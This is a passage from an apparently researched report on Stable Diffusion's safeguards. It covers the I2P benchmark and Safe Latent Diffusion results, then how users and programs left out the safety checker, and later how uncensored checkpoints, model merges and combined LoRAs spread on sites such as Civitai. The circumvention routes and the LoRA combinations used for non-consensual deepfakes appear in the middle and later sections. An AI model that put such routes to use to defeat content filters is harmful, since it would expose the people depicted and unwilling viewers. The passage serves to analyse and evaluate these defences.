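To measure the effect, Schramowski and colleagues built a benchmark called Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P). They searched the gallery Lexica for 26 keywords and phrases covering seven kinds of content, and collected the prompts behind the top 250 images for each keyword or phrase. After removing duplicates they had 4,703 prompts, all written by users of Stable Diffusion.

Lexica finds images by their CLIP embeddings, so a prompt could enter the benchmark because of the picture it produced, regardless of its wording. Perspective API, an automatic scorer of toxic language, rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a filter that blocks bad words in prompts would have missed most of them. A prompt's toxicity score was also only weakly related to how often it produced inappropriate images.

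The team generated ten images per prompt for each configuration, about 47,000 images each time, and judged them with two automatic classifiers. Q16 detects a wide range of disturbing content, but its developers trained it on pictures with little nudity, so the team added NudeNet, which they used to find exposed genitalia. An image counted as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it. These are the shares of inappropriate images for version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion:

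| Type of content | No safeguard | Negative prompt | SLD Weak | SLD Medium | SLD Strong | SLD Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40% | 18% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| Harassment | 34% | 16% | 24% | 17% | 13% | 9% |
| Violence | 43% | 24% | 36% | 23% | 17% | 14% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 16% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| Sexual | 35% | 12% | 23% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| Shocking | 52% | 28% | 41% | 30% | 20% | 13% |
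| Illegal activity | 34% | 14% | 23% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| Overall | 39% | 18% | 29% | 19% | 13% | 9% |

SLD works on every type of content. At its Strong setting, it reduced violent images by about 60%. *Beyond the Safety Tax*, which counted differently, reports that the safety checker reduced them by 13%. SLD's broader list of unwanted content probably explains much of the difference.

SLD mitigated better than negative prompts only at its Strong and Max settings, although Schramowski and colleagues write that negative prompting "leads to worse mitigation than SLD". Medium did no better than a negative prompt overall (19% against 18%), and Weak did much worse. The case for SLD at Medium is that it changes pictures less, but the evidence for this is a set of example images, because the paper's measurements of image quality do not include negative prompts.

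The classifiers were also wrong fairly often. According to Schramowski and colleagues, Q16 tends to flag unobjectionable images, and its false alarm rate is roughly equal to the share of images still flagged at Max, about 9%. They assume that most of those images were harmless. If so, and if the classifiers missed nothing, the true shares of inappropriate images would be about 33% without a safeguard, 11% at Medium and 4% at Strong. The assumption favors their method because it implies that Max removed nearly all inappropriate images. They could have tested it by having people check a few hundred of the flagged images.

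The team also estimated the worst case for someone who ran 25 prompts from the benchmark. Without a safeguard, that person should expect at least one prompt for which 96% of the images were inappropriate. The figure was still 72% at Strong and 60% at Max. False alarms inflate these numbers, since the measure picks out the highest rate among many prompts. Even so, a low average share of inappropriate images does not mean that every prompt became safe.

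They also repeated the test with country names, using the Strong setting. The average share of nude images across the 50 countries fell from 35% to about 9%, and the share for Japan fell from over 75% to 12%. Countries with more nude images without guidance still tended to have more with it, with a rank correlation of 0.52 (1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation).

The 39% baseline is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the team gathered the prompts by searching for inappropriate pictures. I2P is useful for comparing safeguards on the same prompts, and other researchers have used it that way.

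### Image quality and computing cost

Schramowski and colleagues also tested whether safety guidance degrades images made from ordinary captions. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, with lower scores being better. Stable Diffusion alone scored 14.43, and the score rose with the strength of the setting, to 15.81 for Weak, 16.90 for Medium, 18.28 for Strong and 18.76 for Max. The match between image and caption, measured with CLIP, hardly changed.

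Because FID does not always match people's preferences, the Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) paper also reports a user study. Participants saw pairs of images from the same prompt, one with SLD and one without, and chose which had higher quality or which fitted the caption better, or said they were indifferent. Depending on the setting, 62% to 64% of judgements rated the SLD image as equal or better in quality, and 59% to 61% rated it as equal or better in matching the caption.

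Schramowski and colleagues conclude that users slightly prefer the SLD images, but the combined figures do not establish this because they include ties. If everyone had chosen at random among the three answers, 67% would have counted as "equal or better". The fuller breakdown does show that, in the quality comparison, judges were undecided less often and chose the SLD images more often as the settings got stronger. Schramowski and colleagues suspect that this happened because safety guidance adds cheerful content such as happy pets. The safest reading is that most people did not mind the changes, even though the FID score got worse by about 30% at Max.

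The paper has little information on how much computation safety guidance adds. In MindSpore Lab's code, the third noise estimate raises the total per picture from 100 to 150 at the default 50 steps, so each picture takes roughly 50% more computation. The code makes this estimate for every prompt, even harmless ones, starting at the first step because momentum builds up during the warm-up. A negative prompt adds no estimates because it replaces one that the program makes anyway.

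### The model has to know what to avoid

SLD depends on the network's estimate for the unsafe concept. If the network had never learned what nudity or blood looks like, that estimate would carry no information about them, and the safety term could not steer the image away from them. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against removing all inappropriate content from the training data, because the model would then be less able to target and suppress such content. They still recommend curating the data further in serious cases. When they ran SLD on version 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual content out of the training data, the combination did better than either measure alone.

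This dependence makes safety guidance a poor fit for a model that anyone can download. The developer has to leave the unwanted knowledge in the weights so that the sampling code can steer away from it, and anyone can run those weights with other sampling code that doesn't steer. The argument for keeping the knowledge is much stronger when the model runs on a company's own servers, because the company controls both the weights and the sampling code.

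SLD is also limited by the network's learned idea of what is inappropriate. The training images come disproportionately from some social groups, and Schramowski and colleagues warn that this idea may reflect those groups' attitudes. Q16, one of the classifiers that judged the results, has a similar limit because it learned from pictures that people in the United States had rated from immoral to praiseworthy.

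The paper also warns about two kinds of misuse. Because the method suppresses whatever the text describes, someone could use a similar technique to censor a model, for example to keep a political symbol out of its pictures. Someone could also reverse the direction of the guidance to build a model that produces mainly inappropriate content. The paper urges everyone who uses SLD to say publicly what it suppresses, which would help expose censorship to users of online services, who cannot inspect the software themselves. Disclosure would not prevent reversal, and the paper offers no remedy for it, though in practice people who wanted explicit images did not need this method to get them.

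### An optional pipeline that Diffusers no longer maintains

The separate SLD pipeline in Diffusers also works with the ordinary Stable Diffusion weights, according to Hugging Face's early documentation, *Safe Stable Diffusion*. Users could therefore use it by changing the sampling code, without a special model, but they had to know that the pipeline existed.

Users who chose the pipeline with safety guidance got the Medium setting by default and could select one of the other three or rewrite the list of unwanted content. The pipeline also kept the safety checker as a last stage. When the checker flagged a picture, the pipeline replaced it with a black image but also returned the original separately, which users could view "at your own discretion", in the words of the warning message in MindSpore Lab's code.

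The current documentation, also titled *Safe Stable Diffusion*, marks the pipeline as deprecated. The pipeline still runs, but Hugging Face no longer tests it or accepts changes to it.

### Later methods that steer during sampling

Researchers have kept working on the same idea, mostly to overcome the weaknesses of a fixed push. SLD has to use one setting for every prompt, although a faint trace of blood needs much less correction than a severe injury. *Concept Removal Guidance*, a more recent proposal, reports that with negative prompts in general, too strong a push causes artefacts or makes the picture drift from the prompt, while too weak a push fails against people who deliberately word prompts to get past it. The proposed method uses the network's own noise estimates to estimate at each step how much of the unwanted concept is present, and adapts the push accordingly.

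*Detect-and-Guide* (2025) applies safety guidance only to the unsafe region of the picture, which it locates at each sampling step using the network's cross-attention maps. These maps show how strongly each region of the picture responds to each word of the text. To make the maps outline unsafe content accurately, the method first tunes the representation of a few words on a small set of images with marked regions. This requires a little training, which SLD did not, but the rest of the picture should change much less.

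SLD's single list of unwanted content is another problem. *When Safety Collides* (2026) computes a separate safety direction for each category of harm, by comparing the network's estimate for the harmful text with its estimate for the prompt. It finds that these directions diverge during sampling, with conflicts across prompts, categories and denoising steps. The conflicts also affect safeguards that work on the text instead of the latent. If avoiding violence means raising a number in the latent and avoiding nudity means lowering it, no single push can do both. SLD combines 20 terms into one text and one estimate, so its direction is probably a compromise that suits some categories better than others. This may partly explain why its results at Max range from 6% for sexual images to 14% for violent ones, although the classifiers' false alarms could explain some of the gap.

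Newer image models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a transformer in place of the U-Net. *SafeRoPE* (2026) argues that many existing safeguards are hard to apply directly to these models because they were designed for U-Nets. The SLD formula does not refer to the U-Net and in principle works with any latent diffusion model that uses classifier-free guidance, but methods that rely on the network's inner layers have to be redesigned. *SafeRoPE* finds that unsafe content in the newer models is concentrated in a small number of attention heads, the components that relate parts of the text and picture to each other. It suppresses that content by rotating the signals in those heads, and reports that image quality stays high.

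## How the two safeguards were switched off

### Whoever runs the program decides

Neither safeguard is part of the weights. The safety checker runs when the complete image is already in memory, and a flagged image becomes a black square only because the program is written to replace it. Safety guidance acts earlier, during sampling, but a program that leaves the safety term out of the sampling formula gets ordinary classifier-free guidance from the same weights.

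This arrangement works well on a company's own servers, where users of a system like DALL-E 2 cannot change the program. A Stable Diffusion user has the weights, the program and the computer, so the person whom a safeguard is meant to stop also decides whether it runs. A checker that recognised every explicit picture with no false alarms would have been just as easy to leave out.

The developers could have made removal harder, for example by packing the checker and the image decoder into one file that is difficult to separate. This would probably have delayed removal only briefly, since one capable person could separate them and share the result with everyone else. It also would not have affected the copies that had reportedly leaked around 17 August, two days before the filter existed. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media and technology for families, describes a similar problem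 with later releases in its review of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI's July 2023 update aimed to prevent some of the most objectionable content, but according to the review, people who build applications can easily remove the new protections or use an older version.

### Three ways to run without the checker

People ran Stable Diffusion without the checker by editing a program, by assembling a pipeline that lacked it, or by using a program that never had it.

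The first way to disable the safety filter was to edit a copy of CompVis' own sampling script so that it skipped the check. The code after the check didn't depend on its result, so the edited copy worked as the script had before Esser merged the safety checker into it.

The second way to disable the checker was to load the model without it. Developers could do this without changing the Diffusers code because the library builds a pipeline from separately stored parts, and the checker is one of them. The parts are separate so that researchers can exchange one text encoder or U-Net for another.

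In the third case, the user ran sampling code that other programmers had written for the published weights, often with a graphical interface. Many of these programmers left the checker out or turned it off, and their choice applied to everyone who installed their software, including people who had never heard of the checker. Nobody has counted how many people ran the model in each of the three ways, but this one required the least knowledge.

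Whether a user got the safety filter depended on the program they ran, not on the version of the model. In 2022, Boykis mistook this for a difference between two versions of Stable Diffusion, one without a filter that people download and run themselves, and one with a filter that they run through Diffusers. Both routes use the same weights, and CompVis' script for people who downloaded the model also included the filter.

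Safety guidance ran only for people who chose its separate pipeline, so there was little need to remove it. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the safe pipeline's output records whether guidance was disabled, but this helps only people who want the safeguard, such as application builders checking how a given picture was made.

### From the release to an official option

A couple of days after the public release, Mind Matters' *New Text-to-Art Image Generator Easier to Misuse, Critics Say* (2022) told readers that they could disable the safety classifier. It quoted a TechCrunch article of 24 August in which Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, called the leak on 4chan "unfortunate" and said the company was working with ethicists on responsible release.

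By the autumn, at least one public website, Lexica, was generating images that the checker would have blocked. Schramowski and colleagues, who had drawn their benchmark prompts from Lexica's gallery, tried its recently added image generator with examples they knew the checker withheld. Lexica generated them, apparently without any restrictions, and they concluded that "there seems to be an interest in deactivating this safety measure". They tested only selected examples and didn't establish whether Lexica had removed the checker or built its service on code that never included it. Either way, Lexica had full control over its own servers and had chosen, or at least allowed, unfiltered output.

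In October 2022, version 0.5.1 of Hugging Face's Diffusers added an official option to remove the safety filter. A day later, a post in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a discussion thread for a fast.ai online course on how diffusion models work, announced the option as "a simpler way to disable the safety filter". The post told readers to use it only for experiments and research, not in "production services, demos or anything facing the public", and warned that they might otherwise breach the licence.

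The Diffusers changelog, which Safety CLI reproduces, describes the change that introduced the option more mildly, as "more customizable options for safety checker". Patrick von Platen, a developer at Hugging Face, wrote the change, which gave people a supported way to leave out the checker. About two months earlier, in August, Esser had merged a branch that von Platen wrote to add the checker to CompVis' script.

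The official option to leave out the checker changed less than it seems to, because people had been running the model without one since before the public release. The option also let Hugging Face attach a warning to the practice. When a developer loads a version 1 model without the checker, Diffusers displays a message from Hugging Face with a reminder of the licence and a recommendation to keep the filter in anything open to the public. A user who had edited a script saw no such message. But the option also made leaving out the checker a normal, supported choice for people who would not have edited a program themselves.

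The Diffusers pipeline for version 2, released in November 2022, came without a checker; the model's developers had filtered the training images instead. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, another thread on the fast.ai forum, one participant found the library's warning confusing because it told users they had disabled the checker, when the pipeline did not include one by default. On 24 November, patrickvonplaten (2022), in *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker*, changed the model's configuration so that the warning no longer appeared.

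The old message was wrong for version 2, so removing it was reasonable. But a developer who moved an application from version 1 to version 2 could now lose the checker without warning. Someone in the fast.ai thread who ran a Twitter bot that posted Stable Diffusion images had noticed the loss. They considered the checker important for the bot and could not find documentation on how to add it back.

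### What each program did by default

The following table compares the defaults of the main programs. "Absent" means that the program had no checker unless the user added one.

| Program | Safety checker by default | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| CompVis' sampling script, August 2022 | On | A user who wanted no filter |
| Diffusers with version 1 models | On | A user who wanted no filter; official option from October 2022 |
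| Diffusers with version 2 models | Absent | A user who wanted a filter |
| Diffusers with SDXL, a larger model from 2023 | Absent | A user who wanted a filter |
| AUTOMATIC1111's web UI, at first | Built in, but off | A user who wanted a filter |
| AUTOMATIC1111's web UI, after the filter's removal | Absent; available as an extension | A user who wanted a filter |
| InvokeAI, November 2022 | The installer asked | Everyone chose during installation |
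| ComfyUI | Absent; available as an add-on | A user who wanted a filter |

AUTOMATIC1111's web UI, named after its pseudonymous developer, is a browser interface that does its computing on the user's machine. It included CompVis' checker, behind an NSFW filter setting that was off by default, until AUTOMATIC made the code change *remove NSFW filter and its dependency*. The change deleted the setting, a 42-line file that loaded and ran the checker, and the three lines that called it. It also removed the Diffusers library from the web UI's required software. AUTOMATIC replaced the call with a general hook that lets any extension process each batch of finished pictures.

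The web UI therefore still allowed filtering, and the message accompanying the change told users where to find the filter. Ecosyste.ms' *stable-diffusion-webui-nsfw-censor*, an entry in an index of open-source software, dates that extension's repository to 10 December 2022. By late 2024 it had 116 stars (GitHub bookmarks) and 47 forks, small numbers for an add-on to one of the most widely used interfaces. Stars don't measure installations, but they suggest that few users sought out the filter once the program no longer included it. The web UI also had its own sampling code, so its users never saw the warning in Diffusers.

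According to *NSFW Checker*, a documentation page from 30 November 2022, the installer for InvokeAI, another interface, asked each user whether the checker should be on by default, and users could change their answer later. InvokeAI blurred flagged pictures and added a warning icon, whereas the original checker blacked them out. The team avoided the name "safety checker" because the software occasionally flagged innocuous pictures and frequently missed violent and gory ones.

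According to InvokeAI's page, explicit pictures could also appear briefly in the interface's optional preview, because the checker examined only the final version. Users with both the checker and the preview on would see a coarse version of the picture before it was blurred. The team advised them to turn off the preview and planned to blur it in future versions.

InvokeAI did not apply the invisible watermark that CompVis' script added to help others recognise machine-made pictures. Its team experimented with the watermarking library and concluded that the available version could not reliably read back any marks it might be writing. InvokeAI did store the prompt and settings in each file's metadata. Like the checker, the watermark was a step in the sampling code that every new program could adopt or skip.

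ComfyUI users connect the stages of image generation as nodes in an on-screen diagram. ComfyOnline's *ComfyUI-safety-checker* describes an add-on node that runs CompVis' original checker on finished images and replaces flagged ones with a black placeholder. RunComfy's *ComfyUI safety checker* lists it as an extension that users install separately. Both pages come from companies that host ComfyUI, so they are indirect evidence that the program itself lacks the check, but the add-on would have little purpose if ComfyUI already included it.

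### The reasons people gave

False alarms were the most common complaint in public discussions. In *How to disable the NSFW filter?*, BasToTheMax estimated that the filter had flagged about 75% of their creations, with prompts such as "pizza" and "cat". This is one person's impression, and it is far above the rate of 1% to 5% that Leu and colleagues measured on ordinary photographs. The filter replaced flagged images with a black square, so users could not see whether it was right.

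In *NSFW for chest xrays*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a researcher reported that the filter had flagged many chest X-rays that the model had slightly altered. More noise led to more flags. A chest X-ray shows an unclothed torso, which may bring its embedding close to one of the 17 concepts, though nobody in the discussion tested this. Another participant said "the safety checker is not great", and others explained that Diffusers had an option to leave it out. The checker had no benefit for this researcher, who had no audience to protect, and its errors interrupted the experiment.

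Other research required unfiltered output. Rando and colleagues had to see what the filter blocked to find out what it missed, and Schramowski and colleagues needed images generated without any safeguard as the baseline for their own method. A checker that nobody could turn off would have made both studies harder.

People with modest computers had a practical reason to turn the checker off, because it used a lot of graphics memory. InvokeAI's team measured 1.2 gigabytes for the checker on top of the 3.4 that version 1.5 of the model needed, about 35% more. The team warned that the checker would not run successfully on cards with less than 6 gigabytes, and that it reduced the size of the pictures people could make. A 4-gigabyte card therefore could not hold the model and the checker together. Speed mattered much less, since the check added about a second per picture, which the team described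 as generally not noticeable.

Some application builders disabled the checker because it replaced flagged pictures with a black square. Lightrun's *Allow safety checker pipeline configuration that returns boolean array* reproduces a request from a developer who complained that Diffusers offered only the full checker or none. The developer wanted the checker to flag a picture without altering it, so that an application could cover the picture and let adults click through, as Reddit does with explicit posts. Schramowski and colleagues similarly noted in the supplement to their paper that the checker produces many false positives but is suitable for warning users and preventing the display of a picture. Developers would probably have kept the checker in more applications if it had returned a warning, because users could then have clicked past a false alarm to see the picture.

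People also appealed to artistic freedom. The Decoder's *stable diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reports that a community moderator made this argument during the dispute over version 2. Painters and photographers have long depicted nudes, and the checker's list of sexual concepts does not distinguish an artistic nude from pornography. This is a good reason to let adults turn the filter off at home, but a weaker objection to having it on by default, since an artist could quickly remove the checker but could not easily restore what the developers of version 2 had left out of the training.

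These reasons come from people who explained themselves on developer forums and in documentation, so they are probably more respectable than the full range of motives. The people making pornographic pictures of celebrities on 4chan had no need to request a feature or justify themselves. Many sensible complaints about false alarms therefore do not show that most people who ran without the checker did so for that reason.

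### Where Hugging Face drew the line

Hugging Face accepted that researchers and individuals would run the model without the checker but recommended that public services keep it. The reasoning is that a person working alone can decide what to look at, while visitors to a website have not made that decision and may include children. InvokeAI gave similar advice and added that offering an unfiltered public server might be illegal in some jurisdictions.

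The maintainers of one public demo on Hugging Face's site applied the rule strictly. In *Safety checker is way too sensitive*, Krebzonide complained that the demo blocked harmless pictures and proposed a button to turn off the checker. Krebzonide had copied the demo, disabled the checker in the copy, and found that the blocked pictures were nearly identical to one that had passed. A maintainer refused to add the button because the model sometimes produced explicit pictures and the team did not want people to misuse it on Hugging Face's site, but said users were free to copy the demo or download the model for personal use.

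Krebzonide's unfiltered copy was also running on Hugging Face's site. So even on computers it provided, Hugging Face relied on each demo's owner to follow the rule, and it would have needed to check the copies to enforce it.

Distinguishing public from private use leaves many of the people who can be harmed unprotected. Hugging Face's *Diffusers' Ethical Guidelines* list deepfake exploitation and non-consensual impersonation among the risks of the technology. Someone can make a deepfake of another person at home, where Hugging Face tolerated unfiltered use, and then post it publicly, so a rule about which websites run a filter does not protect the person shown.

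The licence was supposed to cover such cases, because it restricts how people may use the model wherever they run it. CompVis (2022) also requires anyone who releases a derivative version under other terms to keep at least the same restrictions on use. The restrictions therefore formally apply to every copy of the model, even in a new program without the checker, but enforcement depends on someone finding a violation and acting on it.

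### When an operator runs the check

An operator can enforce safety filters on a hosted model because customers receive only what the operator's program returns, even if anybody can download the model itself. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* describes filters on both prompts and outputs in the company's own applications and in the interfaces (APIs) that other software uses to access the model. Customers cannot remove these filters, but they can download one of Stability AI's open models and run it without them.

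Operators do not always use this control. According to Replicate's *Safety checking*, Replicate always runs a checker on its website for SDXL and for Flux, a newer family of models from Black Forest Labs, but API customers may turn it off. Replicate allows this because the checker "can sometimes be too restrictive or generate false positives", and it suggests that these customers can use their own checker or a third-party service.

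This division makes some sense because API customers are mostly developers with their own products. The people who use those products still cannot change the filter, but the developer now decides whether there is one. The developer can replace the standard checker with a better one or, if careless, run without any.

Hosting also makes it easier to keep a checker in place across versions of a model. Replicate applies the website's check to the original SDXL and Flux models and to every further-trained version on its platform. This works because the check examines the picture, regardless of which weights produced it. When people run models themselves, the checker can be lost with each new version or program. For example, Replicate runs SDXL with a checker, but the Diffusers pipeline for the same model has none.

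Other operators have made different business decisions about filtering. Eachlabs, which sells access to many companies' image and video models, filters NSFW content by default and lets customers disable the filter only for certain models. For the others, its system keeps filtering even if the customer asks to turn the filter off. A program on the user's own computer could not enforce this restriction. Runware's *Is there a way to filter out NSFW content?* (2026) describes filtering as something that customers enable and configure in their requests.

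### What the default was still good for

The checker protected people who had no interest in removing it. The model sometimes produced sexual pictures that nobody had asked for, and the checker blocked many of them for people who loaded version 1 through Diffusers in 2022, even if they didn't know the checker existed.

The safety checker was also a component that application builders could use straight away, and several asked for it when it was missing. In *Safety Checker*, yekta asked the maintainer of a model without one to restore it so that the model would work with the usual Diffusers setup, noting that people could still deactivate it. In *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, a developer using a fine-tuned model learned that the checker was not tied to any particular version of Stable Diffusion, and that another participant had tested it on such a model and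 found that it worked. *SDXL Safety Checker* offers similar help to people who wanted to add the 2022 checker to SDXL.

Because the checker was separate from the image model, it was easy to remove and also easy to attach to models its developers had never seen. Safety guidance was almost as easy to add. The developer m1guelpf recommended it to other application builders because it worked with the models they already had and, for users of Hugging Face's library, was "literally a one line change". He put a version on Replicate and kept the original checker running after it, so the checker could still black out a picture that got past the guidance. He also warned that safety guidance might produce worse pictures or miss some content.

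PromptLayer's *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* gives the only available count of the checker's use: 1,236,752 downloads, with no date or period, of the separate copy that CompVis published on Hugging Face. Version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion includes its own copy, so loading that model would not have added to this number. The downloads probably came largely from software that fetched the checker on its own, as the web UI's old filter and the ComfyUI add-on did. They are not a count of people, because a server may download the same file many times.

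No comparable figure exists for people who ran the model without the checker. A program on a home computer doesn't have to report whether it filters images, and skipping the checker involves no separate download that could be counted. The available numbers show that developers kept using the checker as a component, but not what share of all Stable Diffusion images passed through it.

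## Uncensored checkpoints and LoRA add-ons

Turning off the safety checker only gave people the pictures that Stable Diffusion could already make, and some users wanted more. Kotaku, summarising a TechCrunch report, described one large community as frustrated that existing image models made poor pornography. Changing the sampling code could not fix that, because what a model can draw depends on its weights. But anyone could download the weights and, with a good graphics card, train them further.

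### Fine-tuning and merging

Fine-tuning continues the original training, with the same noise-estimating task, on a much smaller set of new pictures. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants better pictures of livestock and trains a model further on images of cows. The network can already render light, composition and texture, so the new pictures only have to shift its weights a little. This takes a tiny fraction of the 150,000 processor hours that the developers listed for the original training run, and it produces a new checkpoint as large as the old one.

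Users tend to call a checkpoint "uncensored" if its makers trained it to draw nudity or other material that the official releases avoid or draw badly. The word doesn't quite fit descendants of version 1, whose weights nobody had censored. For *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model-sharing sites for image models advertised by their makers for uses that the sites' rules prohibit or restrict. The earliest they found date from October 2022, two months after Stable Diffusion's public release. Some of these drew cartoon characters owned by others, and one drew fetish images.

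Merging makes a new checkpoint without any new pictures. If two checkpoints descend from the same original, each weight in one has a counterpart in the same position in the other, and a short program can average them:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = (1 - m)\,W_A + m\,W_B$$

Here $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the weights of the two checkpoints, and $m$ is the share that comes from the second. If a weight is 0.40 in the first and 0.80 in the second, a merge with $m$ = 0.25 sets it to 0.50. The merged model usually has some of the abilities and style of both. Nobody can calculate in advance how the blend will look, so people try several proportions and compare the pictures.

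Excluding LoRAs, the figures from Wang and colleagues leave 357 full checkpoints whose makers disclosed a method, and 211 of those, or 59%, were merges. The makers of the other 784 checkpoints did not say how they built them. Merges are a small share of all 23,947 models in the study because 95% of the models are LoRAs, which the study counts as fine-tuned.

### The arithmetic of a LoRA

A fine-tuned checkpoint repeats billions of bytes that hardly differ from the original. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, stores only the difference, in compressed form. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method for large language models, where it performed as well as full fine-tuning or better, and people who work with image models soon adopted it. The training leaves the original weights untouched and learns two thin matrices for each layer that it adapts:

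$$W = W_0 + \alpha\,B A$$

$W_0$ is the layer's original weight matrix, with $n_{\text{out}}$ rows and $n_{\text{in}}$ columns. $B$ has $n_{\text{out}}$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n_{\text{in}}$ columns. The maker of the LoRA chooses the rank $r$. The scale $\alpha$ sets how strongly the add-on affects the layer.

The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W_0$, so the program can add the two. For example, if $B$ is the column (1, 2, 0) and $A$ is the row (2, 0, 1), their product is a matrix with the rows (2, 0, 1), (4, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). Six stored numbers therefore determine nine changes, but every row has to be a multiple of the same pattern. At rank 8, each row can be any mixture of eight patterns. LoRA works because teaching a trained network one new subject or style usually takes few patterns.

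The saving grows with the size of the matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of LoRA parameters for one matrix as $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$. For a matrix of 768 by 768, the count is:

- full matrix: 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights
- LoRA at rank 8: 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288 weights

The LoRA needs 48 times fewer numbers, or about 2% of the full matrix. At rank 32, it would need 49,152, a twelfth.

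Users can apply a LoRA in two ways, which *DAgent* (2025) describes for language models. They can keep it as a separate file that the image program applies when it runs, or they can permanently add the product to the original weights, producing an ordinary checkpoint. Of the 211 merges above, 63 added LoRAs to a checkpoint this way. With a separate file, the user can turn $\alpha$ up or down, and setting it to zero restores the original model.

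### Why the small files spread

A full checkpoint takes up gigabytes, while one of the 30 most downloaded add-ons on Civitai, the largest exchange for image models, gives its size as one megabyte in its title. A user can keep one checkpoint and hundreds of LoRAs on an ordinary disk, and a site can host the LoRAs cheaply.

LoRAs also take little data and computing time to make. Hawkins and colleagues found makers who reported using as few as 20 pictures of a person, and an online tutorial that advertised results in 15 minutes with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Because that figure was advertising, it is probably a best case. They conclude that a consumer-grade laptop is enough, but few laptops have that much graphics memory. Even so, one hobbyist with a high-end gaming computer can do what in 2022 looked like a job for a company.

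A program can load two LoRA files at once by adding both to the base weights, $W_0 + \alpha_1 B_1 A_1 + \alpha_2 B_2 A_2$, with a separate scale for each. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge et al., 2024) describes research on mixing several LoRAs so that a model can handle new tasks. Two or three add-ons usually work together, even if they were made independently, but too many at high strength spoil the image.

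Users can combine LoRAs, which defeats rules that judge one file at a time. One LoRA may reproduce an actress's face and another may draw explicit scenes with no particular person in them, and each might pass a site's rules. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) points out that Civitai made it easy to combine the two kinds into pornography of a real person, although its guidelines forbade such images. Users can also combine them on their own computers, where no moderator sees it.

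A LoRA only works with the kind of model it was made for, which keeps old models in use. People with a large collection of add-ons for one base have little reason to switch, whatever safeguards a newer model has. Wang and colleagues identified the base model for 22,135 of the models they studied. The most common base was an anime-focused descendant of SDXL (7,917 models), but versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion still accounted for 4,812.

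Many LoRAs respond to a trigger, a word or phrase that calls up the subject they were trained on. Wang and colleagues found published triggers for 77% of the models they studied, and a large portion of these triggers had little relation in meaning to what the model draws. A filter that checks prompts for explicit words would therefore miss many of these triggers.

### Unstable Diffusion and the refusal by Kickstarter

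The community that Kotaku described was Unstable Diffusion, which grew up on the chat service Discord. In November 2022 TechCrunch's *Meet Unstable Diffusion, the group trying to monetize AI porn generators* reported that its operators were building a business around AI systems for generating high-quality pornography. Several hundred donors were together giving more than $2,500 a month through the membership service Patreon. Arman Chaudhry, an administrator, said that the team had grown to over 13 people in two months and spoke of creating tools for "professional artists and businesses".

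In December the group asked for $25,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Its grand, rather indirect pitch compared the project to the invention of the printing press and promised a model that could "better handle human anatomy", according to CBR's *Kickstarter Bans Project Involving AI Generated Art*. *Kickstarter shut down the campaign for AI porn group Unstable Diffusion* (Silberling, 2022) reported on 21 December that the campaign had reached $56,177 from 867 backers before Kickstarter suspended it. In *Kickstarter Bans AI Art project*, a backer who posts as darjr copied Kickstarter's notice, which cancelled the backer's $30 pledge and said there would be no charge.

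Kickstarter's reasons for acting are less clear than accounts of a "porn ban" suggest. Its notice gave only general grounds, such as misrepresentation or a breach of the letter or spirit of the rules. 80 Level's *Kickstarter Changes Guidelines for AI Projects on the Platform* reports a public statement in which chief executive Everette Taylor put the company "on the side of creative work and the humans behind that work" and said it would consider whether a project copies or mimics an artist. *Kickstarter Boots AI-Generated Art Projects* also links the change to protests over the campaign. Artists were protesting against AI images in general at the time, and Kotaku thought the campaign had arrived at the right moment to make Kickstarter review its policies. Kickstarter's earlier guidelines also prohibited pornography, according to its later statement *An Apology*, which describes the difficulty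 of writing content rules that also suit Stripe, a payment company. Either the objection to AI art or the rule against pornography would have been enough to stop the campaign.

The refusal cost the group more than $56,000 but did not stop anyone from sharing models. Withholding money works best against projects that need a lot of it, such as training a large model from scratch, but people were making LoRAs at home at almost no cost.

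### Civitai becomes the main exchange

Civitai opened in November 2022. Its founder, Justin Maier, a developer in Boise, Idaho, started it as a "passion project" for people who wanted to share models based on Stable Diffusion, according to Goldman's *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*. A year later it had 10 million unique visitors a month. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that it also raised $5.1 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Kickstarter had turned away a group that planned to make explicit models, but Civitai got funding as a general exchange where thousands of people published such models alongside other kinds.

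The site resembles a social network. Members upload models and the pictures they make with them, add tags, leave ratings and follow each other. They can also generate pictures on the site and tip creators in Buzz, a virtual currency that costs a dollar per thousand. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes the site's bounty system, in which users post paid requests for particular kinds of AI-generated content, as a feature that comparable sites lack.

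Some makers earn money elsewhere and use the free models as advertising. Wang and colleagues traced one group of 668 models across three sites. Almost all of them linked to the same order form, with prices for 649 characters and art styles available as LoRAs, and to the same list of 914 completed commissions. Most of these models generated pornography or characters from films, comics and games.

Civitai prohibited showing real people in a suggestive context, but this rule covered only what visitors could see on the site. Hawkins and colleagues found that a model of an identifiable person could stay up as long as its sample pictures were not explicit. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025.

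Removing a model from one site often leaves copies on others. Of the models Wang and colleagues found, 41% were copies that a site had mirrored from elsewhere. One archive listed 997 models that Civitai had already removed. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 4chan users who make fake nude images, found that almost all the explicit models they shared came through a single archive. The original host had deleted 63% of the models on that archive at least once, and all were still available through other links.

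### How many models, and what they draw

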